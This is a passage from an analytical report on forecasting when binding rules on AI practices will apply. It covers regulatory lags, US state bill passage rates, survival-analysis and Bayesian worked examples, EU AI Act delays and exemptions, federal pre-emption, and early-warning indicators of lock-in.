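China had hardly any regulatory gap at home, although its rules took effect more than eight months after the capability was announced abroad. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT there, and Baidu, the Chinese search company, opened its rival chatbot to the general public on 31 August 2023, 16 days after the rules took effect. This matters for lock-in because Chinese developers never had the chance to build a large business on unregulated chatbots, while American and European developers had years to do so.

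Italy acted unusually fast for a government with suitable law. All 27 EU countries had the same data protection law in March 2023, and only Italy used it to halt the service. Its four months was the fastest result, and most of the others never issued a comparable order. Existing powers make a quick rule possible, but a forecaster also needs to estimate whether anyone will use them.

Public attention may be part of what makes regulators act. In the 2026 analysis, recorded regulatory events on AI rose from 0.15 per month before ChatGPT to one per month afterwards, while press coverage of AI was the most enthusiastic it had ever been. Disasters had prompted much of the earlier safety regulation, but no disaster prompted these events. Statistical tests could not establish whether the attention caused the rules or whether attention, products and laws were all growing together.

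### Which figures suit an AI forecast

Few published lags are worth using in a forecast, because the starting event, the final event and the powers of the government concerned must all match the forecasting question.

| Question about an AI practice | Figure to start from | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| When could a regulator restrict it under a law it already enforces? | 4 to 9 months from a prominent launch | These are the regulators that acted; most did not |
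| When would a new EU law apply to it? | 4 to 6 years from the formal proposal | Add a year or more for fines and for older products |
| How long from official listing as a hazard to a phase-out? | 7 years or more | Assumes that a procedure already exists |
| When would a worldwide treaty restrict it? | 13 years from the first strong evidence, at best | Ozone had few producers, who came to favour a limit |
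| When would the US Congress pass a law on it? | No completed case for language models | Use the unfinished cases, not a median |

The row on new EU laws is based on only two laws, the AI Act at 51 months and the data protection law at 76. It is still the most useful of the long figures because it starts with the proposal, a public event that a forecaster can date to the day. It leaves out the years before a proposal, which may be the longer part for a practice that nobody in Brussels is discussing yet. EU institutions can also move faster when they amend an existing law, so a proposal to add one practice to the AI Act's list of bans should take less time than the Act did.

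Several well-known figures for policy lag do not suit an AI forecast. The lags of 55 to 58 years for mercury, DDT and PCBs, and of a century for climate change, are for worldwide action on damage that took decades to appear. Applying them to a national rule on chatbots would make lock-in look nearly certain. The lags of 23 years for aviation and 58 for telephones are counted from when almost nobody used the invention, whereas ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users after two months. The four-year lag for nuclear power would apply only to an AI that a government had developed itself and kept secret.

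The lags of five to nine months are accurate for China but should not be averaged with those of other jurisdictions. Chinese regulators can issue a binding measure without a parliamentary vote, and they add one narrow regulation at a time. An average across the four jurisdictions would not describe any of them, and would change whenever an analyst added a country.

The remaining difficulty is the United States, where many of the leading AI developers work. Federal regulators spent two years on one milestone for self-driving vehicles, which a transport agency already oversaw. Congress had passed no general law on language models by the end of 2025, more than three years after ChatGPT's release, so the lag is longer than three years and its full length is still unknown.

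## Estimating when a binding rule on an AI practice will apply

In the United States, a state legislature, a federal regulator or an appeals court may make a binding rule on AI before Congress does, so a forecaster has to allow for all of them. For example, no binding American rule yet addresses chatbot developers' practice of training on users' conversations unless the users object. A scorable question is whether a rule requiring consent will apply in at least one US state by 31 December 2029. A forecaster can estimate the answer in five steps.

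1. List every route by which a rule could arrive: a federal statute, a regulator using powers it already has, a court ruling, a state law, or a foreign law that companies follow everywhere because running two versions of a product costs more.
2. Find a base rate for each route from past cases, including the cases that have not finished.
3. Adjust each rate for the practice. A route with a live bill and organised supporters deserves more than the average.
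4. Allow for the delay between the day a rule passes and the day it applies, and for the chance that lawmakers postpone or weaken it in between.
5. Combine the routes. Multiply together the chances that each one fails, and subtract the result from 1.

The first step alone can change a forecast substantially. State legislatures could plausibly pass a rule on chats but are unlikely to pass one on scraping, because federal copyright law already overrides most state laws on copying.

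### Cases that have not finished

The second step usually goes wrong because researchers drop cases that are still open, as happened in the study of EU chemical phase-outs. The statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard remedy in 1958. Medical researchers use it for trials in which some patients are still alive at the end.

Suppose a forecaster follows ten practices, each from the month it came into wide use. Five received a binding rule, after 8, 14, 26, 38 and 52 months. The other five still had none when observation stopped, at 20, 30, 44, 60 and 60 months. For each month in which a rule arrived, the forecaster calculates the fraction of practices still under observation that got through the month without a rule, then multiplies it by the estimated share still without a rule after the previous such month.

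| Month | Practices under observation without a rule | Fraction that got through the month | Share still without a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 14 | 9 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 26 | 7 | 6/7 | 69% |
| 38 | 5 | 4/5 | 55% |
| 52 | 3 | 2/3 | 37% |

The third row includes only seven practices because observation of one stopped at month 20. That practice counts in the calculation until then and is left out afterward, so nobody has to guess its outcome.

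The estimated chance of a rule within 36 months is therefore 31 percent, and the median wait is 52 months. Dropping the five unfinished practices would raise that chance to 60 percent, because three of the remaining five had a rule within 36 months, and would halve the median wait to 26 months. Counting the unfinished practices as ones that will never get a rule would instead lower the estimated chance of a rule by month 60 from 63 percent to 50 percent.

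The table can also be used to calculate the figure forecasters need most often, the chance that a rule will soon apply to a practice that has already gone some time without one. If a practice has gone 24 months without a rule, the chance of one in the next 12 months is 1 − 0.69/0.80, or about 14 percent.

Ten cases support only a rough estimate, and the 95 percent range around the 31 percent figure runs from about 11 to 70 percent. The method also assumes that cases that dropped out of observation were as likely to get a binding rule as those that stayed. This is reasonable if they dropped out because the practice began recently, but not if the forecaster stopped tracking practices that no legislator cared about. Practices that died out on their own need a separate category, because they are no longer awaiting a rule.

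### How many state bills become law

State legislatures have written most American AI law, so their passage rates are the most useful base rates for the United States, but published counts disagree. *How different states are approaching AI* (Dawson, Desouza and colleagues, 2025) uses a list kept by the Brookings Institution, a research organisation. Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) made their own count for the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, in *The State of State AI*. MultiState.ai, which tracks state legislation, published its totals in *2025 State of State AI Policy*.

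| Source | Period | Bills | Passed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawson and colleagues | 2025, to 27 June | 260 | 22 | 8.5% |
| Gluck and colleagues | 2025, to October | 210 | 20 | 9.5% |
| MultiState.ai | 2024 | 634 | 99 | 15.6% |
| MultiState.ai | 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 11.9% |

Other totals for 2025 range from about 100 measures to 159 laws. The lower figure is from the Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader* (2025), which cites the National Conference of State Legislatures, and the higher is from New York University's Center on Technology Policy.

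Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an AI bill. Gluck and colleagues left out bills that only mention AI in passing, change criminal law, or deal with elections, housing or public education. MultiState.ai included them, and its total is nearly six times as large. Of its 144 laws, 67 restrict deepfakes, 27 impose no requirements, and 22 bind only public bodies. Only 28 put duties on private companies that develop or use AI.

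Trackers also disagree about what counts as passing. Nine of the 20 bills the Future of Privacy Forum counted as successes were still waiting for a governor's decision. The difference matters most in California, where the legislature sends the governor many bills at once in September. In mid-September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom had signed several bills on chatbots and independent audits but had not yet decided on others, including one against firing workers based solely on an automated system's output (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*).

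The date of the count may matter even more. By 20 October 2025 the Brookings list had grown to 386 bills, according to *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026). States had passed 44 of the 114 bills on how governments organise and oversee AI, and 15.5 percent of those on transparency, the largest group. Those two groups alone imply at least 65 passed bills, or 17 percent of the list, twice the June rate. Part of the rise may come from changes to the list, because few legislatures introduce many bills after June. But anyone who took the June figure as the full-year rate would have counted pending bills as failures, which biases the estimate in the opposite direction from dropping unfinished cases.

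Rates by subject are even less reliable. In June, Dawson and colleagues found that states had enacted none of 53 bills on sexual deepfakes and child abuse images, and none of 33 on elections, but 6 of 13 on employment. By the end of the year, MultiState.ai was reporting that deepfakes were the most common subject of new laws. Timing explains some of the difference, and differing definitions probably explain the rest. The Future of Privacy Forum's rates by category, of 15 to 26 percent, are inconsistent with its overall rate of 9 percent, so a forecaster should not use them.

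For a rule that puts duties on AI companies, a passage rate of 5 to 10 percent per bill seems reasonable. The upper figure is close to the Future of Privacy Forum's. For the lower one, I divided the 28 laws with private duties that MultiState.ai counted by the 589 private-sector AI bills that the National Conference of State Legislatures tracked in 2025, which gives about 5 percent. The 589 figure is from IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026). Dividing by all 1,208 bills would give 2.3 percent, but most of those bills never proposed a duty on companies.

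### From a bill to at least one law

The chance that some state will act is higher than the chance that any one bill will pass. If legislators introduce eight bills and each has a 5 percent chance, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34 percent, assuming the outcomes are independent. The true figure is lower because bills on one subject tend to be copied from one another and to face the same opponents, so they often fail together.

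Most bills on an AI practice can fail while the number of states that regulate it grows quickly, as happened with companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and emotional support. California and New York passed the first laws on them in 2025. In the first half of 2026, legislators introduced more than 100 further bills, and 14 became law, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026). A forecaster who looked only at the failure rate of individual bills, which was well over 80 percent, would have missed the rise from two states with such a rule to about sixteen. The first state's law probably makes the next more likely, because other legislators can copy a text that has already passed a governor's review.

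Brennen counted 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. Legislators in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI-related bills, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the start-up advocacy group Engine. From these counts, about 7 percent of bills appear to have become law, but the two sources define AI bills differently and several legislatures were still sitting. California later enacted several bills on chatbots and digital replicas of people, according to CCIA (2026).

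Broad AI bills have been much less successful than narrow ones. Colorado passed a general law on "high-risk" AI systems in 2024, and about 25 of the 210 bills the Future of Privacy Forum tracked in 2025 took a similar approach. No new general law of that kind passed, and 19 of those bills never got beyond introduction. Texas did pass an AI law that year, but only after removing many of its duties on private companies. A forecaster should therefore ask whether the version of a bill that could pass would still bind the practice in question.

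### What predicts a state law

Brookings researchers have published two studies, one on which states introduce AI bills and one on which states pass them. Both used qualitative comparative analysis, which classes each state as having or lacking certain conditions and looks for combinations that go with an outcome. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (January 2026) found that states introduced many AI bills if they leaned Democratic and had younger populations, or if they were rich and had Democratic governors. Republican-leaning states, and states with older and poorer populations, introduced few. The first combination accounted for between half and three quarters of the high-activity outcome, which is the closest the study comes to an effect size.

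The passage of bills followed a different pattern. In their March 2026 study, Denford and colleagues found that bills tended not to pass in states with a weak business environment or few highly educated workers, and also in rich states that lean Democratic. The last group includes some of the most active legislatures. The researchers suggest that technology companies there persuade legislators to slow the bills down, but the study did not measure lobbying, so this is a guess. A more basic weakness is that six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways and there are only 50 states, so some combinations are bound to fit by chance. Most of the bills counted as "not passed" were also still pending.

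The difference between the parties is clearer in the Future of Privacy Forum's figures. Democrats introduced more than 75 percent of the bills but Republicans sponsored nearly 41 percent of those signed, so a Republican bill was at least twice as likely to become law. Earlier in the year, before California's governor signed a large batch, the Republican share of signed bills was closer to 75 percent. Republican bills were more likely to pass partly because they more often dealt with liability protection and government use, which meet less resistance from industry. In 2026 the parties looked more alike. Brennen found that by July, 61 percent of states under full Republican control had enacted at least one AI law, compared with 69 percent of those under full Democratic control.

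Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US state artificial intelligence legislation*, analysed which states adopted AI laws and how individual legislators voted. States with higher unemployment and inflation adopted fewer, and Democrats and liberals were more likely to vote for bills with consumer protections. These are correlations from years when states had passed few AI laws. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, emailed more than 7,000 state legislators about AI policy, randomly assigning each to receive a story, expert information or only a description of the sender. Stories and expert information attracted about equal interest, and both attracted more than the description alone. The experiment is good evidence about what gets legislators' attention, but it measured clicks and sign-ups rather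 than bills, so it can't be used to estimate how often bills pass.

The studies justify only modest adjustments to a forecast. A rich, Democratic-leaning state is likely to introduce AI bills and, because it introduces many, will probably pass some. Whether it passes a particular bill depends more on how narrow the bill is and who opposes it than on the state's wealth or politics.

### From passage to application

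California's 2025 law on the most advanced models applied about three months after the governor signed it, but rules often take much longer. Colorado's high-risk law was due to take effect in February 2026, 21 months after it passed. Legislators postponed it to June 2026, and FKKS (2026) still gave that date while a further revision was under way. They then significantly reduced the law's scope. A forecast based only on the law as passed in 2024 would have been wrong about both the date and the content.

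The EU AI Act's duties on high-risk systems slipped in the same way. They were to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and from 2 August 2027 to AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending the Act. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have applied.

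| High-risk duties | Original date | New date | Delay | Time from the 2021 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months | 79 months |
| Safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months | 87 months |

The preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which would have made compliance much more expensive than expected. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes mostly cosmetic and argues that Brussels has only gained time. She thinks the Act regulates too much, so she objects that the delay left the duties largely intact. If she is right that the underlying problems remain, a forecaster might put the chance of another postponement at 20 or 25 percent.

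Other parts of the Act applied on time. The first bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models that August. Neither needed the technical standards that the high-risk duties depend on. The amendment also banned systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. This ban applied from 2 December 2026, about a year after the Commission proposed the amendment. A new ban within an existing law can therefore take effect several times faster than a duty that needs standards and inspectors. Such duties have taken six and a half to more than seven years, so the range of four to six years for a new EU law is too short for them.

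### What the EU exempts

The amended Act does not apply the high-risk duties to a system already on the market or in use before the relevant date, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The amendment clarifies that this protection applies to the type and model of the system rather than to each copy. A company that lawfully sells one unit before the date can therefore keep selling that model afterwards, with no additional obligations or certification, as long as the design stays the same.

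Suppose that in November 2027 a company sells one employer a program that ranks job applicants. In 2029 it can sell the same program to a thousand more employers without meeting the duties, while a competitor that makes its first sale in January 2028 has to meet all of them. So the postponement also gave companies another 16 months to get their products exempted, and a company with a nearly finished product has a good reason to find one customer before the duties start to apply.

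The protection does not cover the Act's bans, so a system that generates sexual images without consent is illegal however long it has been on sale. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, a deadline the amendment did not change. Providers of systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video and were on the market before 2 August 2026 received only four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to start marking their output as artificial.

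How much the exemption matters will depend on what counts as a significant change. The Act's original preamble equates it with a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the first compliance assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. This definition is hard to apply to exempt systems because they never had such an assessment. If regulators decide that replacing the underlying language model is a significant change, most exempt products will lose the exemption at their next model upgrade. Otherwise, a company could keep upgrading a product indefinitely without losing the exemption. On the three-way test, the first reading would probably lead to "continued under real conditions" and the second to lock-in.

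### Washington against the states

Pre-emption, the power of federal law to override state law, could entirely block state legislation, the most active route to binding AI rules in the United States. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to attach a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it.

President Trump then tried to discourage the states with an executive order on 11 December 2025. It set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court if they were not "minimally burdensome", and told the Commerce Department to explore withholding federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. It said the federal government should not pre-empt some categories of state law, including child safety and data-centre infrastructure.

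An executive order cannot cancel a state law, but Congress can, and a court can strike one down if it conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That is right about presidents but slightly too strong about agencies, which can sometimes override state law where Congress has given them the power.

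In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years and write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). By early December 2026 Congress had not passed this proposal or any other general pre-emption of state AI laws.

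States have mostly kept passing AI laws. Only 29 had enacted one by July 2026, compared with 39 a year earlier, and Brennen thinks federal pressure may be one cause. But he found no sign that states with more broadband money at stake or under one-party control had held back more than others. Four states that passed AI laws in 2025 (Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas) also hold no regular session in even-numbered years, which explains a good part of the drop. The order seems to have had more effect on which subjects legislators chose. They moved towards child safety and data centres, which the order had marked as safe, although both would have drawn attention anyway.

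Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections and will control them from January 2027. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to survive but think the elections could lead to a federal standard. President Trump can still veto bills until January 2029. A moratorium on state laws with nothing offered in return now has little chance, so pre-emption would most likely come as a bargain, with one national rule for companies that includes some duties Democrats want.

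A moratorium on state AI laws that imposes no federal duties prevents states from regulating a practice and leaves it unregulated for as long as the moratorium lasts. It would also suspend the state laws that already cover some practices. A moratorium combined with a federal standard may bring a binding rule forward, if the standard covers the practice. A forecaster should therefore estimate the chance of pre-emption and the content of the federal law separately.

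### A rule on training with chats

The five steps can now produce an estimate for the question about consent to training on chats. No study has measured most of the inputs, so several are judgments that another forecaster could reasonably make differently.

For state law, suppose legislators introduce four relevant bills in each of 2027 and 2028, each with a 5 percent chance of passing. Later laws would probably apply too late to count. The chance that at least one bill passes would be 34 percent if their outcomes were independent, but it is perhaps 25 percent because similar bills tend to pass or fail together. Colorado's experience suggests that a law may be delayed or lose the relevant duty after it passes, so the forecaster gives it an 80 percent chance of applying in time with the duty intact. The state route therefore has a 20 percent chance of producing a binding rule in time.

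The other American routes to a binding rule are less likely. A federal statute gets 4 percent because Congress has enacted hardly any AI bills. A consent requirement from a regulator gets 5 percent because the FTC's warning to companies covered only unannounced changes of terms. A court ruling gets another 5 percent. Foreign law adds nothing to the estimate because developers can offer Europeans different settings.

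The chance that all four routes fail is 0.80 × 0.96 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 69 percent, so the chance of a rule is 31 percent. Without the state route it would be 13 percent. If the forecaster gives a 20 percent chance that Congress closes the state route in time without itself requiring consent, the estimate becomes 0.8 × 31 + 0.2 × 13, or about 27 percent.

The estimate is more sensitive to the passage rate than to pre-emption. Allowing for pre-emption lowered the estimate by 4 points, while using a passage rate of 10 percent per bill instead of 5, which is still within the range the trackers support, would raise it from 27 to about 37 percent. Spending an afternoon reading the bills on chat data, to see how many would bind developers and how similar bills have fared, would therefore improve this forecast more than following the news from Washington.

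## Early-warning indicators and when to act on them

The 27 percent estimate for a rule on chats is only the chance that the rule comes in time. How much developers would then have to change depends on how hard the practice is to reverse by that date. Forecasters can track that difficulty with early-warning indicators, which are measurable quantities that change before a practice is locked in.

Most of the ten indicators below track one of the ways a practice becomes hard to reverse, but incidents track the pressure for a rule.

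| Indicator | What to measure | Public source | Frequency | Mechanism | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of adoption | Change in the share of firms or people following the practice | US Census Bureau business survey | Every two weeks | Returns that rise with adoption | Includes firms that barely use it |
| Dependent work | Share of work that would stop without the practice | Census supplements, academic surveys | Every year or two | Habits and lost skills | Managers guess, and often report use instead |
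| Switching cost | Time and money needed to move to the best alternative | Court papers, legislative inquiries, company filings | Irregular | Investment that fits one practice | Firms facing a ban exaggerate; firms under investigation play it down |
| Tied investment | Spending that would lose its value if the practice ended | Company accounts, investment reports | Quarterly or yearly | Investment that fits one practice | Totals include chips and buildings with other uses |
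| Political money | Lobbying and campaign spending on both sides | US lobbying and election filings | Quarterly or more often | Industry as a constituency | Filings list broad subjects, seldom single practices |
| Exemption requests | Number and size of firms asking lawmakers to spare them | Consultation replies, proposed amendments | With each bill or rule | Expectations | Firms ask for more than they need |
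| Insurance and procurement terms | Whether insurers cover the practice and public buyers accept it | Insurers' filings, contract notices | Irregular | Expectations | An exclusion may only mean that insurers cannot price the risk |
| Standards | Technical standards that assume the practice | Work programmes of standards bodies | Irregular | Parts that have to fit one another | Committees also write standards to restrict a practice |
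| Incidents | Reported harms that somebody traced to the practice | Public incident databases | Continuous | Pressure for a rule | Reports rise with use and press interest |
| Copies in circulation | Files and modified versions outside the developer's control | Model-hosting sites | Daily | Copies | Repeat downloads inflate it; private copies are missing |

Dependent work and switching cost are the most direct indicators of how hard a practice would be to reverse, but they have the poorest data. Adoption has the best data, which is probably why people quote it so often.

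### Many firms use AI, but fewer depend on it

The US Census Bureau sends a survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). In September 2023, 3.7 percent of businesses had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks, and by late 2025 about 10 percent had (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18 percent. Most of that jump came from the new wording, so joining the two series would make it look as if adoption had almost doubled within weeks. Under the new question, the figure rose from 17.3 percent in early November 2025 to 24.6 percent in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

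The figure also depends on whether the analyst counts firms or workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18 percent of firms used AI last winter, but that these firms employed 32 percent of workers. The share of workers is better for forecasting political resistance, since an industry's political strength depends partly on how many voters work in it. Willison calculates that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI by October 2026.

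Firms' plans predict adoption fairly well. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that about 9 percent of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and that adoption at the end of June was in line with this. Businesses have since slightly underestimated their AI use. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 20 and 23 percent of businesses surveyed from December to May expected to be using AI within six months. The actual share had passed 23 percent by early October.

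A firm's use of AI is weak evidence that it depends on AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 percent of their firms used AI, the executives averaged only 1.5 hours a week with it, and nine in ten saw no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. Most of these firms could probably have stopped using AI without much disruption. But these figures date from early 2026, and averages across all firms don't separate out those that had already reorganised around AI, such as software companies.

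None of these surveys isolates a single practice. A firm that reports using AI may rely on a model trained on scraped text, a Chinese open-weight model or neither, and no official survey distinguishes these cases. For a practice that only a few developers follow, such as training on chats, the share of firms that have adopted it is uninformative. Counting the people who use the resulting products makes more sense. Bengio and colleagues put the weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more by early 2026.

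### Money, witnesses and incidents

American companies and other private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Much of that is not tied to any single practice, and public spending also needs to be broken down. Of the roughly $20.4 billion that the US government committed to AI between 2013 and 2024, $15.9 billion went to grants and only $3.9 billion to contracts. Contracts are a better sign than grants that the state depends on a practice, because an agency that buys a service may be unable to work without it, as with Clearview's immigration contract.

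The witnesses at congressional hearings on AI partly show who has access to legislators. Between the Congress of 2017–18 and the present one, industry's share of witnesses rose from 13 to 37 percent. Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group, but a mixed category that includes non-profits and civil society was slightly larger, having risen from 26 to 38 percent. The share of government officials fell from 35 to 10 percent, and that of academics from 26 to 15 percent. Because organised groups on both sides gained, industry's growth alone would exaggerate the shift in political strength. Witness lists also measure only access to legislators, which is easier to get than their votes.

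Lobbying filings are a closer measure of influence, but a company typically reports one total for all its lobbying each quarter. To estimate spending on one practice, a forecaster has to read the issue descriptions and guess how the company divided the money.

Insurance terms can change quickly. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Firms whose insurers adopt these clauses carry the risk themselves, which makes the affected practices less attractive. If insurers later dropped the exclusions for one practice but kept them for others, that would be good evidence that businesses had come to treat that practice as permanent.

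Recorded AI incidents rose 55 percent, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, according to AI Info Trend's *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About Governance Gaps*. AI use among American businesses roughly doubled between early 2024 and late 2025, so there may have been fewer incidents per user. The total is still useful for predicting regulation, because legislators react to the number of victims they hear about and seldom adjust for the number of users.

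### How long it takes anyone to notice

Indicators help only if somebody sees them in time. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, proposes a way to measure the delay for robots that run on general AI models. Liu, who directs research on such robots at an institute in Shenzhen, divides governance lag into three intervals:

- **Observational lag** runs from a deployment to the point where its effects on people's tasks are reliably visible.
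- **Institutional lag** runs from a verified signal to a substantive response.
- **Distributive lag** runs from measurable effects on wages, hours or regional employment to the arrival of support for the people affected.

Liu's institutional lag ends with a substantive response, which is one that changes an enforceable duty, opens a formal review, starts a funded programme or delivers help. Speeches and preliminary consultations do not count. A response lag ends with a binding rule, which is a higher bar because an agency can open a review and then do nothing. A forecaster who treated the institutional lag as the time to a rule would expect the rule too early.

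Liu's warehouse example shows why the first interval can be long. Robots take over moving goods while workers still pick, pack and check them. Nobody loses a job and job titles stay the same, so the change barely shows up in employment statistics. Counting robots does not help much either. Manufacturers worldwide had 177 industrial robots per 10,000 employees in 2024, but that figure does not show which robots run on general models or which tasks they took over.

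Liu wants analysts to report each interval together with the share of deployments it covers. Suppose an agency reacts within three months to every problem it verifies, but only a tenth of warehouses have to report anything. The agency's institutional lag is three months, which sounds excellent, but it knows nothing about the other nine tenths of warehouses.

Nobody has yet measured these lags for robots, and Liu concedes that few robots with general models have left the pilot stage. But the method works for other practices, such as Clearview's. A newspaper exposed Clearview in January 2020 and France ordered it to stop in 2021, an institutional lag of under two years. If the third interval can cover compensation as well as help for workers, it was still open more than six years after the exposure, when an American appeals court cancelled Clearview's settlement.

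The observational lag also determines how out of date an official's information is. In October 2026, an official relying on year-old data would have thought that about 17 percent of American businesses used AI, when nearly 25 percent did. The Census Bureau's survey avoids that error because it runs every two weeks. By contrast, the public spending figures in Stanford HAI's 2026 report end in 2024.

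### Why counting laws says little about lock-in

Totals from the several organisations that track AI policy are nearly useless for forecasting lock-in, mainly because a law that changes nothing developers do can still count in full. Journalists often use these totals to judge whether governments are catching up.

Stanford HAI, which publishes the AI Index, counts the AI laws and regulations that governments have adopted. Among G20 countries, the United States passed the most AI laws between 2016 and 2025, with 25, followed by South Korea with 17. US states passed 150 AI laws in 2025, counting only those whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". Federal agencies and the White House issued 58 AI-related regulations that year, up from one in 2016.

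Many of those 58 regulations don't restrict anyone. The White House issued 28 of them, and Stanford HAI's examples include separate orders on removing barriers to AI development, challenging state AI laws in court, and AI in schools. They also include the withdrawn rule on exporting model weights. The state laws that Stanford HAI highlights include Montana's Right to Compute Act, which limits what the state government may restrict. Stanford HAI warns that the number of regulations does not measure their significance, since one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones.

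The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, collects policies of every kind in *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* (2025), which covers initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. Official contact points in those countries help keep it up to date. It is a good source for what a government says it is doing, but officials have little reason to record that a policy failed. *The OECD.AI Index (technical paper)* (2026) describes a separate measure that combines indicators of national AI capabilities with progress in carrying out the OECD's recommendation on AI.

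AGORA, run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), holds the full text of more than 1,000 laws, regulations and standards, according to CSET's *Expanded Collaboration to Boost Critical AI Governance Data and Tracking Tool*. It covers only documents that deal directly with AI and leaves out general laws, such as civil rights statutes and the common law of injury, as ETO's *Documentation* explains. This is a serious gap for forecasting lock-in, because much of the legal constraint on AI practices so far has come from general laws. A forecaster who relied on AGORA would miss the copyright law that cost Anthropic $1.5 billion, the data protection law that let Italy halt ChatGPT, and the Illinois biometric data law that cut Clearview off from most private customers.

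AGORA also contains many documents that never became law. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, which used a language model to classify about 1,000 AGORA documents, warns that the collection is mostly proposed American documents, the majority of them federal. It also found that the model tended to overstate what the documents covered.

Other tools measure intentions or preparation. Carvão and colleagues' tool scores how strongly a policy text emphasises goals such as safety or national security, without judging whether the policy would work. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses governments' readiness on six dimensions, including whether they can detect and respond to incidents. Readiness should shorten the lag, but a well-prepared government can still exempt a practice.

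The legal scholar Cary Coglianese distinguishes a regulator's activity, the behaviour of the firms it regulates and the state of the underlying problem, and prefers to measure the last. The trackers measure activity. To provide evidence about lock-in, a tracker would need to record which practice each law binds, whether the law exempts existing products, and what the firms were doing a year after it took effect. A researcher could reasonably start with AGORA, searching the documents that became binding for grandfathering clauses. This would give the first estimate of how often AI rules exempt existing products.

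### How an indicator changes a forecast

An indicator is useful if it appears more often among practices that become locked in than among the rest. Suppose firms sought exemptions early in 80 percent of past cases that ended in lock-in, and in 20 percent of the others. A forecaster who had put the chance of lock-in at 30 percent, and then learned that firms following the practice were seeking exemptions early, would raise the estimate to about 63 percent.

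Out of 100 practices like this one, we would expect 30 to be locked in, with firms seeking exemptions in 24 of those cases. We would also expect firms to seek exemptions in 14 of the 70 cases without lock-in. The indicator therefore appears in 38 cases, 24 of which end in lock-in, so seeing it raises the forecast from 30 percent to 24/38, or about 63 percent. If firms are not seeking exemptions, the forecast falls to 6/62, or about 10 percent.

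The same calculation is quicker with odds. The likelihood ratio is the indicator's frequency among locked-in cases divided by its frequency among the rest, here 80/20 = 4. Multiply the odds before the news by this ratio:

30/70 × 4 = 1.71, and 1.71 / (1 + 1.71) = 63 percent.

An indicator that appears in 60 percent of locked-in cases and 40 percent of others has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, and would raise a 30 percent forecast to 39 percent.

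No one knows these rates for AI practices, because hardly any have gone from adoption to a binding rule and a later check. Older technologies could supply rough estimates. Suppose researchers coded the random sample of 60 studies by the Office of Technology Assessment and found 15 lock-ins, with early exemption requests in 12 of them and in 9 of the other 45 cases. The ratio would again be 4, but with so few cases it could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 7.6, which would put the updated forecast between 48 and 76 percent. The researchers would have to code each indicator as it stood before the rule, since requests for exemptions look more important once they have been granted.

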